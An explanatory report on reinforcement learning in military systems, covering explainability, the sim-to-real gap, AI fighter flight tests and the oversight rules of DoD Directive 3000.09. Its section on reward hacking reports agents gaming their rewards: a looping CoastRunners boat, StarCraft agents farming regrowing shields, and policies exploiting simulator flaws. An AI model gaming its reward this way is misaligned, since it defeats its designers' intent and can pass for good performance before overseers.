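# Reinforcement learning in military systems and the explanations operators require

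## Reinforcement learning and what it means to explain a learned policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by acting, usually in a simulator, and receiving a numerical reward for the results. RL programs have beaten top professionals at Go and at the video game Dota 2. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also lists data-centre management and the control of plasma in fusion reactors among its uses. Developers now use RL to teach large language models mathematics and coding.

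Armed forces have tried reinforcement learning (RL) on air combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an RL agent that Lockheed Martin built for a contest of simulated F-16 dogfights run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five rounds to none. Its builders chose a scoring formula and a set of training conditions, and the agent learned through training how to turn, climb and line up a shot. A commander or investigator who asks why such a system did something therefore has no written rule to look up. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to answer that question by other means.

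### The training loop

Suppose an army wants a small drone to patrol a perimeter, spot vehicles and return before its battery runs out. At each step of training, the drone's software (the "agent") receives an observation consisting of its position, speed, battery charge and camera image. It then selects an action, such as turning left or heading for base. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward, say 10 points for spotting a vehicle, minus 1 for every step in the air and minus 100 for a crash. A learning algorithm then adjusts the software slightly so that actions with good results become more likely in similar circumstances. Pope and colleagues needed up to a month of such training to get the best performance from each of their component policies.

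Most of the theory depends on four definitions. In them, $s$ is the state, meaning the full situation, and $a$ is an action. The drone usually observes only part of the state.

The policy is the learned rule for choosing actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$$

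The reward function turns what happened at one step into one number:

$$r_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discounted return adds up the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, normally lies between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which may well mean accepting a low reward at the next step.

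The Q-value is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, estimates these values from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update rule as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

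where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Say the drone's current value for "climb" is 2.0. It climbs, loses a point for the step, and arrives in a state whose best action has a value of 6.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ the target is $-1 + 0.9 \times 6.0 = 4.4$, and the estimate moves from 2.0 to 2.24. The only reward so far was a penalty, and the value of climbing still went up, because climbing led somewhere promising. Over many repetitions value seeps backwards in this way from the events that earn reward to the actions that made them possible.

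### Why the result is hard to read

In a tiny problem, the Q-values fit in a table that a person could inspect. A drone with a camera has far too many states for that, so engineers approximate the values, or the policy itself, with a neural network. Each component policy in the dogfighting agent was a network with one hidden layer of 12,288 neurons, and it set aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. The connections from that layer to the four controls alone have more than 49,000 weights, and no single weight represents a manoeuvre. A separate network chose among three component policies ten times a second, so an engineer could see whether the "aggressive shooter" or the "conservative shooter" was in control, but not why that policy then turned the aircraft left.

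Delayed rewards also make a learned policy harder to explain. Pope and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward 69 steps away still counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a full engagement could run to 15,000 steps. The reason for a control movement may therefore be a reward dozens of steps later. Dharna and colleagues call the corresponding problem in training the credit assignment problem. When a reward arrives, the algorithm has to determine which of many earlier actions should get credit for it. A supervisor watching the patrol drone has the reverse problem, because the drone climbs a minute before it gets the view of the road that justified the climb.

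The designer's documentation gives limited help in explaining a learned policy, because it specifies the reward but not the behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) gives a complete reward function for a dogfight in nine lines. A collision scores −1. When the agent is 10 to 100 metres behind its opponent, it scores 1 for pointing straight at the target, and the score falls to 0 at 30 degrees off. The same scale applies with negative scores when the opponent is behind the agent, and everything else scores 0. The formula has no term for speed, altitude or how to turn, so the agent's choices about these come from training.

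### Reward earned in the wrong way

An agent can score well on a formula this short without doing what its designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress round it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

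DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a "shaping" reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn, and notes that such rewards can change which behaviour is optimal. "Potential-based" shaping rewards do not. Roughly, the designer gives every state a score and rewards only the change in score, so a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing overall. Designers can rarely avoid some form of shaping. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the only built-in reward was for keeping the opponent within a narrow cone ahead of the aircraft's nose, and an untrained agent might never achieve this by chance. Pope and colleagues therefore added reward terms for position, closing speed and altitude, and revised them while a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks.

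Combat rewards can fail in the same way. Dharna and colleagues report a case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents let them recover and then shot the shields down again instead of finishing the units off. A patrol drone that earns 10 points per sighting might likewise lose and re-find the same parked lorry repeatedly. Nobody had foreseen the lagoon loophole, but designers can close the loopholes they do foresee. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024), for example, gives its final dogfight reward for a missile hit and nothing for ramming.

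### The gap between simulation and the world

Training by trial and error means a great many crashes, so most of it happens in simulators, and no simulator is exact. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, which is what that difference does to a given policy. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$, the performance gap is

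$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Simulators rarely model batteries, although a real battery's voltage drops under load and with age. A drone trained to climb hard with an ideal simulated battery will get less thrust in real flight than it did in training. Turbulence is chaotic and hard to model at all. Worse, a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, which is a form of reward hacking.

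Simulation and reality can differ at every point of the loop, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sorts these differences into gaps in the observation, the action, the next state and the reward. Better physics would not close all of them. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot rewarded for pushing a part to the right depth when the part would not hold in a real fixture. It also notes that any gap grows in closed loop, since each slightly wrong action leads to a slightly wrong next situation.

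Pope and colleagues encountered this even in the laboratory. Identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor, probably because of rounding. These differences compounded 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss, so the team had to truncate the numbers to get consistent results. Their simulator also supplied every reading without sensor noise. An explanation of why a policy acts as it does in such a simulator is good evidence about the simulator but weaker evidence about an aircraft.

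Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy can still succeed without an exact simulator if it is robust to the differences between simulation and reality. They cite drone-racing policies that learned in simulation and then outperformed human champions.

### What people mean by an explanation

The word "explanation" is used for several different demands, and a supplier can meet one while failing the rest. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US committee's review of research on people working with AI systems, separates display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. On the patrol drone, the screen might read "returning to base, battery 31 percent". Explainability means giving the logic or factors behind an action afterwards, such as that the drone turned for home because a headwind made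 the last leg take too much battery.

The committee thinks that in fast operations, operators will base decisions mainly on the display, while explanations will improve their mental model of the system for next time. It also records a dissenting view that people under such pressure cannot spare the attention to evaluate the system, so they have to gain that understanding from training and briefings beforehand or from the debrief afterwards. On either view, a paragraph of reasons is of little use during an engagement.

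Interpretability is a property of the policy itself. A policy written as a short decision tree, with rules such as "if charge is below 30 percent and the headwind is strong, return", needs no further explanation. Engineers usually explain a large network post hoc, meaning after training, for instance by fitting a readable tree that imitates the network.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually caused the action. A decision tree trained to imitate a drone's network might predict the drone's turns almost perfectly from the battery level, even though the network was responding to the wind. The predictions would be accurate on most days because low battery and strong wind usually occur together. On a calm day with a low battery, an operator who believed the tree would expect a turn that the drone didn't make.

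Traceability concerns records of the simulator, reward function and software version used, the data the sensors delivered, and what the drone did. It is independent of the other properties. A network can remain opaque even when everything is logged. If a drone runs a readable decision tree but keeps no flight log, an investigator has to guess what inputs the tree received.

Explanations also differ in what they explain. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or the whole policy, and notes that the field has not agreed on a scheme. "Why did the drone turn back at the bridge?" is about one action, while "What does it do when the battery runs low?" is about the policy, and explaining single actions, however many, doesn't fully answer it. Other explanations cover how training produced a behavior. Pope and colleagues,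 for example, explain why their shooter policies attacked from every side, including head-on. The reward had no term for the agent's position relative to the opponent's tail, so training gave the policies no reason to get behind the opponent first.

Many of the methods used to answer such questions were developed outside reinforcement learning. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output, began with classifiers, such as programs that label photographs. A photograph has a correct label, and labelling it does not alter the next photograph, whereas the drone has no correct answer to compare its action with, and that action changes what it will observe next. The reasons for the action also include events that have not happened yet. A heat map over the camera image may show that the treeline influenced the drone's action, but it cannot show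 whether the drone was searching the treeline or keeping clear of it.

Unlike a learned policy, a scripted autopilot follows rules that an engineer wrote, so anyone with the code can see which rule it applied. Pope and colleagues observed that autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service were still limited to deterministic, rule-based methods, and attributed this to a general lack of trust in AI. Rules alone do not guarantee a good explanation, though. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could print the chain of rules behind its conclusions, and the National Academies report that such traces improved trust and insight but fell short of what people look for in an explanation.

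Users want explanations so that they can judge when to rely on the system, find its faults, and answer for the outcome. Judging when to rely on it requires trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current situation, and explanations can improve or worsen this match. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations encouraged over-reliance, and others in which explanations had such effects even though they gave the user no new information.

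Developers and testers do most of the fault-finding. Dharna and colleagues describe a programmer who rewarded an agent for finding new screens in the game Pokémon Red. The agent stopped exploring near the start. He looked at the spot where it lingered and saw animated water and flowers, which kept generating "new" screens, and he fixed the problem by raising the threshold for novelty. He needed to know what in the training had produced the behaviour, and he could not have learned that from a display of the agent's current action.

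The commander who sent the drone must account for the outcome, or an investigator must do so after the drone has reported a civilian lorry as a military one. Both need the records and an explanation that is faithful as well as plausible, because other people will act on their findings.

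## Deciding which tasks to give a learned policy

A programme considering reinforcement learning has to decide whether the job needs it and, if so, how much of the job to hand over. These decisions come before any choice of explanation method and determine how much there will be to explain. If a policy steers a drone around a missile site, the operator can review its path on a map. A policy that plans a week of operations gives the commander hundreds of linked decisions to review, and it may not be clear whether they were good until the week is over.

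### Whether the job needs learning at all

For many planning tasks, the established alternative is operations research, in which an analyst writes down an objective and constraints, and a solver searches for the best plan. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, compared this approach with AI in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2024). The task was to route a group of aircraft through defended enemy airspace. The AI typically did worse, which did not surprise them, because solvers are designed for well-posed optimisation problems.

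A solver, however, answers the problem as the analyst wrote it down. If an air-defence radar switches on halfway along the route, the problem changes, and Scholl and colleagues think AI can be more robust and responsive in such cases. They recommend that the US Air Force use RL to re-route uncrewed aircraft as threats appear, with operators judging the results. A headquarters could then send out a new flight plan in seconds rather than minutes. Even if the plan is not the best one, it gives the aircraft something to do at once while operators work out a better route by their usual methods.

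The operator in this scheme has little need to know how the policy found its route, because the operator can inspect the route itself, which will soon be replaced anyway. The scheme still requires engineers to connect each simulator to the AI software once, and the Air Force needs people who know both RL and mission planning. Scholl and colleagues warn that someone who does not know mission planning might not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so could not write a suitable reward function.

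Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) offer a more general procedure in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*. They advise a programme to set measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability for one command process and then assess candidate systems against them. An expert panel helped Walsh and colleagues match ten characteristics of command problems with eight capabilities that a solution might need. Their case studies include conventional computation and human solutions alongside AI, so a programme that follows the procedure may end up without a learned policy.

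### How large a job

Bunch, Hou and colleagues, also at RAND, examined the question of size in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (2024), written for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. They considered the risks of using RL in operational-level command and control, where a commander coordinates forces across a campaign rather than a single engagement. They call such applications "broad", meaning large processes with many steps that lead to a few consequential decisions.

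The researchers reviewed the technical difficulties of using RL on larger problems, set out scenarios for exploring them, and held a workshop that identified challenges, their implications and possible mitigations. The findings are therefore structured expert judgement, backed by a reading of the research literature, and the researchers present the work as a first step.

Bunch and colleagues expect the Department of Defense to have too little data and too few RL specialists, and to struggle to keep the specialists it hires because the field is competitive and well paid. The simulator that trains the agent must cover far more for a campaign than for a dogfight, including supply, weather and the enemy's responses. The need for data grows with the scope of the application, so the department may be able to train only narrower systems. Broader applications also make the training harder to define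 precisely. Bunch and colleagues found published remedies for many of these difficulties individually, but none that addresses all the difficulties a broad application would probably face at once.

Their finding on trust is the most relevant to explanation. They argue that people's reluctance to trust a system whose decisions are opaque and unintuitive may limit RL to "processes currently performed by humans". People cannot reasonably evaluate larger processes, so they are less likely to trust RL with them.

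The argument conflates whether people already perform a process with whether they can evaluate its results. An operator may be able to judge a route that she could never have produced in two seconds, and commanders have always written campaign plans whose merit nobody could verify in advance. If people distrust RL because they cannot evaluate its results, then it should be limited to tasks whose results they can evaluate. These may include some tasks that people do not perform now and exclude some that they do. The workshop could not settle which tasks qualify, because it gathered opinions about trust and did not measure anyone's reliance on a working system.

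Bunch and colleagues advise the department to begin with narrow AI on smaller problems and build from there to broader systems. They add that the department should first understand what advantage RL has over existing technology. Technical evidence at the time supported this advice. Black and Darken (2024), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote that deep RL (RL with neural networks) had yet to reach human-level performance in the long, complex tasks typical of combat simulation.

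Broad problems such as command and control create pressure to give learned policies broader tasks. In fiscal year 2020, the US Army Research Laboratory ran a project on AI for command and control, on the premise that operations against a comparable enemy will require decisions at a speed that may often exceed human cognitive ability. If that is right, commanders will most want a learned policy when the speed of decisions makes it hardest to check.

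### What armed forces have tried

Most publicly reported tests give the software a narrow task in air combat. The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 took place entirely in simulation. Flight tests have followed in the United States and Sweden.

Under a contract from the Swedish procurement agency, the German defence company Helsing put its Centaur agent in control of a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea (Helsing, 2025). Centaur's task was air combat beyond visual range, where aircraft manoeuvre for a missile shot at an opponent the pilot cannot see. Helsing says it trained Centaur by self-play reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises against copies of itself. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports more than 500,000 simulated flight hours of training.

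The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three test flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June 2025. In the third, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off the data from a supporting radar aircraft to see how the agent performed without it. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and then cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for the agent, but neither Helsing nor Saab gave engagement scores that would let outsiders check this.

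The American project Have Remy had an even smaller task, evading a single incoming missile. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin through 2025 to train agents for the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 on which DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had earlier flown AI dogfights. According to Aerospace America, the company developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations, randomising the conditions in the hope that real flight would fall within the range the agents had already met. The best agents moved on to more exact simulators, and at least five went on to about six live flights that autumn.

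The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the simulated missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit, and then the crew took over. The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation carried over to the aircraft, and all agreed that it did. They stressed that they were not measuring how many missiles the agents evaded, since some scenarios allowed no escape. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions and more than 100 test points in flight, but does not specify whether the training method was reinforcement learning. Practice on that scale would fit RL, but also other methods that search for good behaviour in a simulator.

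The company is equally silent about its next project on the same aircraft. In Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an agent used live infrared sensor data to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* dates the flights to April and calls the project Have Heat.

By July the US Air Force had moved beyond its one experimental aircraft. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) describes an AI agent flying one of several F-16s that the service has converted under a programme called VENOM. These aircraft will also be used in a follow-on DARPA programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, though the name is not evidence of how the AI is trained. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026)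 reports the DARPA programme's manager as saying that it is meant to answer hard questions about how trustworthy combat AI is.

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters, are the most obvious use for such agents. It is unclear whether they carry any today. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) describes a four-hour mission in which Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew a General Atomics prototype under one operator on the ground. The report gives no training method. *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) suggests that the present generation would take off, patrol along pre-set waypoints, return and land by itself, and that autonomous missile evasion would come with later aircraft. A conventional autopilot can follow waypoints,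 so "autonomy" in a CCA announcement does not imply a learned policy.

| Date | System and task | Stage | Does the developer or report name RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AlphaDogfight Trials: F-16 dogfights | Simulation | Yes, for Lockheed Martin's entry |
| December 2022 | X-62A: dogfights and long-range combat against simulated opponents | Flight test | Not in The Aviationist's account |
| May–June 2025 | Centaur on the Gripen E: combat beyond visual range | Flight test | Yes, Helsing |
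| Autumn 2025 | Have Remy on the X-62A: missile evasion | Flight test | Not in Lockheed Martin's account |
| Reported February 2026 | Sidekick on the YFQ-42A: CCA mission | Flight test | Not in Oxford's report |
| April 2026 | Have Heat on the X-62A: intercepts using sensor data | Flight test | Not in Lockheed Martin's account |
| July 2026 | VENOM F-16: agent controls flight | Flight test | Not in Stassis's report |
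| September 2026 | Centaur against two former military pilots | Simulation | Yes, for Centaur in 2025 |

These entries run to September 2026, and none records operational service. The last comes from dpa-AFX's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten*, a German wire report on a demonstration for a government minister at which both pilots lost several times. Helsing is building its own uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa, around Centaur and hopes to fly it in 2027. Taylor (2025) reports in *Autonomous fighter jet design CA-1 Europa unveiled by Helsing* that the company aims to have the jet in operational use within four years of September 2025.

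In most of these tests, the agent flies the aircraft and a person makes the wider decisions. DARPA planned this division for Air Combat Evolution. In JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a NATO air-power centre, the pilot trusts the AI to fly but decides on the engagement strategy, targets and weapons. OJ Sanchez headed the Lockheed Martin division behind Have Remy when the company disclosed the project in February 2026. He told Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* that jumping to highly autonomous CCA was "highly unlikely" to succeed without such incremental steps. Sanchez had a commercial interest in selling intermediate products, but the RAND researchers, who had no such interest, gave much the same advice.

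Commercial operators have an easier version of the problem. SERC (2025), a US systems-engineering research centre, lists cooling Google's data centres among the uses of RL. Google reportedly started with software that advised the operators and later let it control the cooling directly, within limits that the operators set. Cooling suits a gradual handover because engineers can measure energy use and server temperature, compare the policy's results with their own daily, and set a temperature that it must not exceed. A commander has no comparable measurements for a campaign, and an opponent will try to make past results a poor guide to future ones.

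### The case for moves that experts do not understand

The cautious approach may sacrifice RL's ability to find unexpected solutions, which is what makes it attractive. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, a 2020 position paper from the German company Aleph Alpha and the University of Duisburg-Essen, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues point out that the designer of an RL system specifies the problem and not the solution. The system can therefore find strategies that no expert would have proposed. Their best-known example is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which overturned long-held ideas about the game.

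They argue that such strategies should also exist outside games, in problems with hidden information, intelligent opponents and resources that must be committed long before they bring any benefit. OpenAI Five, the RL system that beat top players at Dota 2, handled all three at once. According to the paper, each of its agents planned up to 80,000 turns in a match and had up to 170,000 possible actions at each turn. The authors infer that real-world applications lag because of a lack of trust, not a lack of potential. They cite pricing and logistics as well as the study of conflict, and draw on industrial experience, so they do not treat the demand for explanation as specific to the military.

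Existing explanation methods, in their view, fail on these strategies. A common test of an explanation is whether it lets a person predict what the system will do, which works if the expert already understands the problem and can recognise the right action. But an expert who could have predicted AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would have had little need for the system to find it. Fitting a simpler, readable model to the policy does not help much either, because the simpler model is unlikely to preserve the part of the strategy that was beyond human play.

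Andrulis and colleagues call for explanations at the "domain level", in terms that experts with no knowledge of machine learning already use. They borrow these terms from scenario planning and ask for projections of future events, answers to what-if questions, a statement of risk, and a warning when the model may not fit the situation. Suppose a learned plan holds a reserve battalion back for two days. A chart showing that enemy positions contributed 40 percent to the decision would do little to help a commander. She would get more use from a projection that the enemy will move its artillery north if the battalion advances today, an estimate of how often the plan works if the enemy does something else, and a warning that training included few cases with the river this high.

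The paper proposes such explanations but contains no system that produces them and no test with users. It leaves the question of whether they are possible to future studies. Also, if the policy was trained against a mistaken model of the enemy, projections from the same model will repeat the mistake in language the commander finds persuasive, and better wording cannot fix this.

### Whether checking forfeits the advantage

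Together, the RAND finding and the position paper present a dilemma. Users who accept only recommendations they can check against their own understanding will reject the novel ones and keep those they might have thought of themselves. But if they accept recommendations they cannot check, they have no protection against a policy that has learned to exploit a fault in its simulator, because such a reward hack can look the same to them as a brilliant move.

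For now, the advantage given up may be small. Andrulis and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee a superhuman strategy for a given problem, and Black and Darken's assessment of early 2024 suggests that none had yet emerged from complex combat simulations. The benefit also does not always depend on novelty. In Scholl and colleagues' proposal, an ordinary route is useful because it is available within seconds.

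Checking a plan is also often easier than inventing it. An operator can check an unfamiliar route against known radar sites and available fuel without knowing how the policy chose it. But this argument is weak for strategies like AlphaGo's move 37, whose merit depends on consequences that come much later.

People can also learn to understand a policy's surprising moves. Go players have studied move 37 ever since the match. The Dota 2 player William Lee said of OpenAI Five's style of play that "we pretty much just copy now". He could learn from it without a built-in explanation because he had games to watch and a clear record of who won. An armed force could do something similar in exercises, turning a policy's surprising moves into tactics its officers understand before they have to rely on them. Those tactics would still surprise an enemy who had not seen them.

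In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that trust does not depend mainly on understanding the system. Commanders also need confidence in its purpose, its inputs and outputs, and above all the organisation around it, which they gain through training, experimentation and changes to how headquarters work. If so, institutions can change the reluctance that RAND reports. However, Balis and O'Neill drew on published work and interviews, and did not test whether such changes make people rely on AI in the right cases. This matters because, although Sanchez says in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) that people will have to get "comfortable" working alongside AI, comfort is useful only if the system deserves it.

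A record of results can justify relying on a policy without an explanation, and Have Remy shows both the appeal and the limits of doing so. Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to the pilots, but some were not. To go left, a pilot would bank left and pull, but in one case an agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then dived. The crew could allow this because the task was short and they could take over. The project did not set out to establish whether the manoeuvre was a better way to escape a missile.

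To establish it, testers would need many trials. If a policy succeeds in all of $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate $p$ still compatible with that record, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 100 trials $p$ is about 3 percent. For a single trial it is 95 percent, so one success is almost no evidence of reliability. A test team can repeat a missile evasion a hundred times under varied conditions, but a commander fights a given campaign once. Simulated campaigns can supply enough trials, but testers then have to trust the simulator, and Andrulis and colleagues observe that representative testing of strategies in the real world is often impossible. Test results can therefore justify an unfamiliar manoeuvre, while the case for an unfamiliar campaign plan has to rely much more on an explanation. When Andrulis and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet shown that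 the kind of explanation needed would work.

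## Rules on understanding, oversight and audit

The main American rule on autonomous weapons does not apply to the patrol drone described earlier, because the drone is unarmed. If the army added a missile, the rule would apply, even if the learned policy steering the drone stayed the same. The programme would then have to give operators an interface they could understand and auditors a design they could inspect, and it might also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. Most rules on military and commercial AI depend on what a system does and who uses it, and few depend on how engineers trained it. A programme that uses RL therefore has to work out for itself what terms such as "understandable" and "traceable" mean for a learned policy.

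### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds every part of the department, including the services that buy weapons and the combatant commands that use them, and it covers a weapon from design to use. Manufacturers comply with it through their contracts. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon system. It would apply to an armed CCA but probably not to route-planning software at a headquarters, of the kind RAND proposed.

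The directive's clearest requirements are for the interface, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These are all requirements for display transparency. A screen reading "tracking two vehicles, weapon safe, waiting for your selection" would largely meet them without telling the operator why the policy picked out those two vehicles.

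A separate provision on audit requires designers to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The standard rises with the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. The wording requires that people be able to explain the technology, so an engineer who can account for the simulator, the reward function and the training data could arguably satisfy it even if the system produced no explanations of its own. On a stricter reading, nobody can explain a technology without being able to account for its individual actions. The directive defines neither "explainable" nor "relevant personnel", and both readings fit the text.

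The directive also requires the services to set up training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works, what it can do and where it fails, including when an enemy interferes. Crews must gain this understanding before the mission, and it covers the system's whole policy rather than a single action. The directive is therefore close to the dissenting view in the National Academies' review.

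All of these provisions serve a general standard, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive also leaves undefined. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive does not use that phrase and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

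### Which weapons go to senior review

The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and rank potential targets, and it may decide when to fire. An American system that left the firing to the pilot, as Helsing's Centaur did, would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review if the pilot also chose the target.

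An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The directive exempts some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as a gun that protects a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles. It also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, if the targets are objects and not people. A third exemption covers systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

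At the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans. At the second, they ask for a demonstration that the interface, doctrine and training let people exercise judgement, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and how units use the weapon. They also check consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI. A reviewer could use this last check to ask about explanations, but no item on the list requires a programme to show that it can explain a given engagement.

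Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on intention, so two weapons with identical software could be classified differently if only one programme intends the operator to pick every target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the definitions need an update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes a larger change, which is to treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive, with its demand for auditable and explainable technology, would then cover some of the broad command-and-control applications that RAND examined.

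The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the provisions on interfaces and auditability, so a programme that skips the review must still give its operators an understandable interface.

### Where the directive fits a learned policy badly

The directive refers to "AI capabilities" and never mentions reinforcement learning, but nothing in it suggests that a learned policy is exempt. Its requirement that testers analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" seems especially relevant to RL, and the phrase fits the StarCraft agents' trick with enemy shields.

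The provision on correcting faults is harder to apply. Tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data, and reviewers want proof before fielding that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. An engineer can edit a faulty rule in an afternoon, but correcting a learned policy may mean changing the reward function, retraining for as long as a month, as with the dogfighting agent, and repeating the tests. The directive sets no time limit, so someone has to decide whether a month of retraining meets the requirement.

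A second difficulty is that the text does not specify whether retraining counts as changing a weapon's algorithms. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from those already approved, to the point where it falls outside the earlier approval. Retraining changes the network's weights, and so its behaviour, but may leave the learning algorithm and the size of the network unchanged. Further testing is a partial safeguard, since changes made after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate checks that critical safety features still work.

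The directive also calls on testers to look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the system moves between them. This suits software with distinct modes, such as patrol, intercept and return. For Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, a table of modes would show when the agent switched from the aggressive shooter to the conservative one, but not a change in how the aggressive shooter flew.

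Much therefore depends on the detailed rules written under the directive, which requires the Pentagon's research and engineering office and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethical principles into practice. A separate Pentagon manual, 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

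### Traceable and governable AI

The five ethical principles date from February 2020, and the directive reproduces them in full. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. For an RL system, the documentation would naturally include the versions of the simulator, the successive reward functions and the reasons for each change. A reviewer could use it to reconstruct why Pope and colleagues' shooter policies attacked head-on. It would be much less useful for finding out why the aircraft turned left at a particular moment, which would also require flight logs and some method of explaining single actions.

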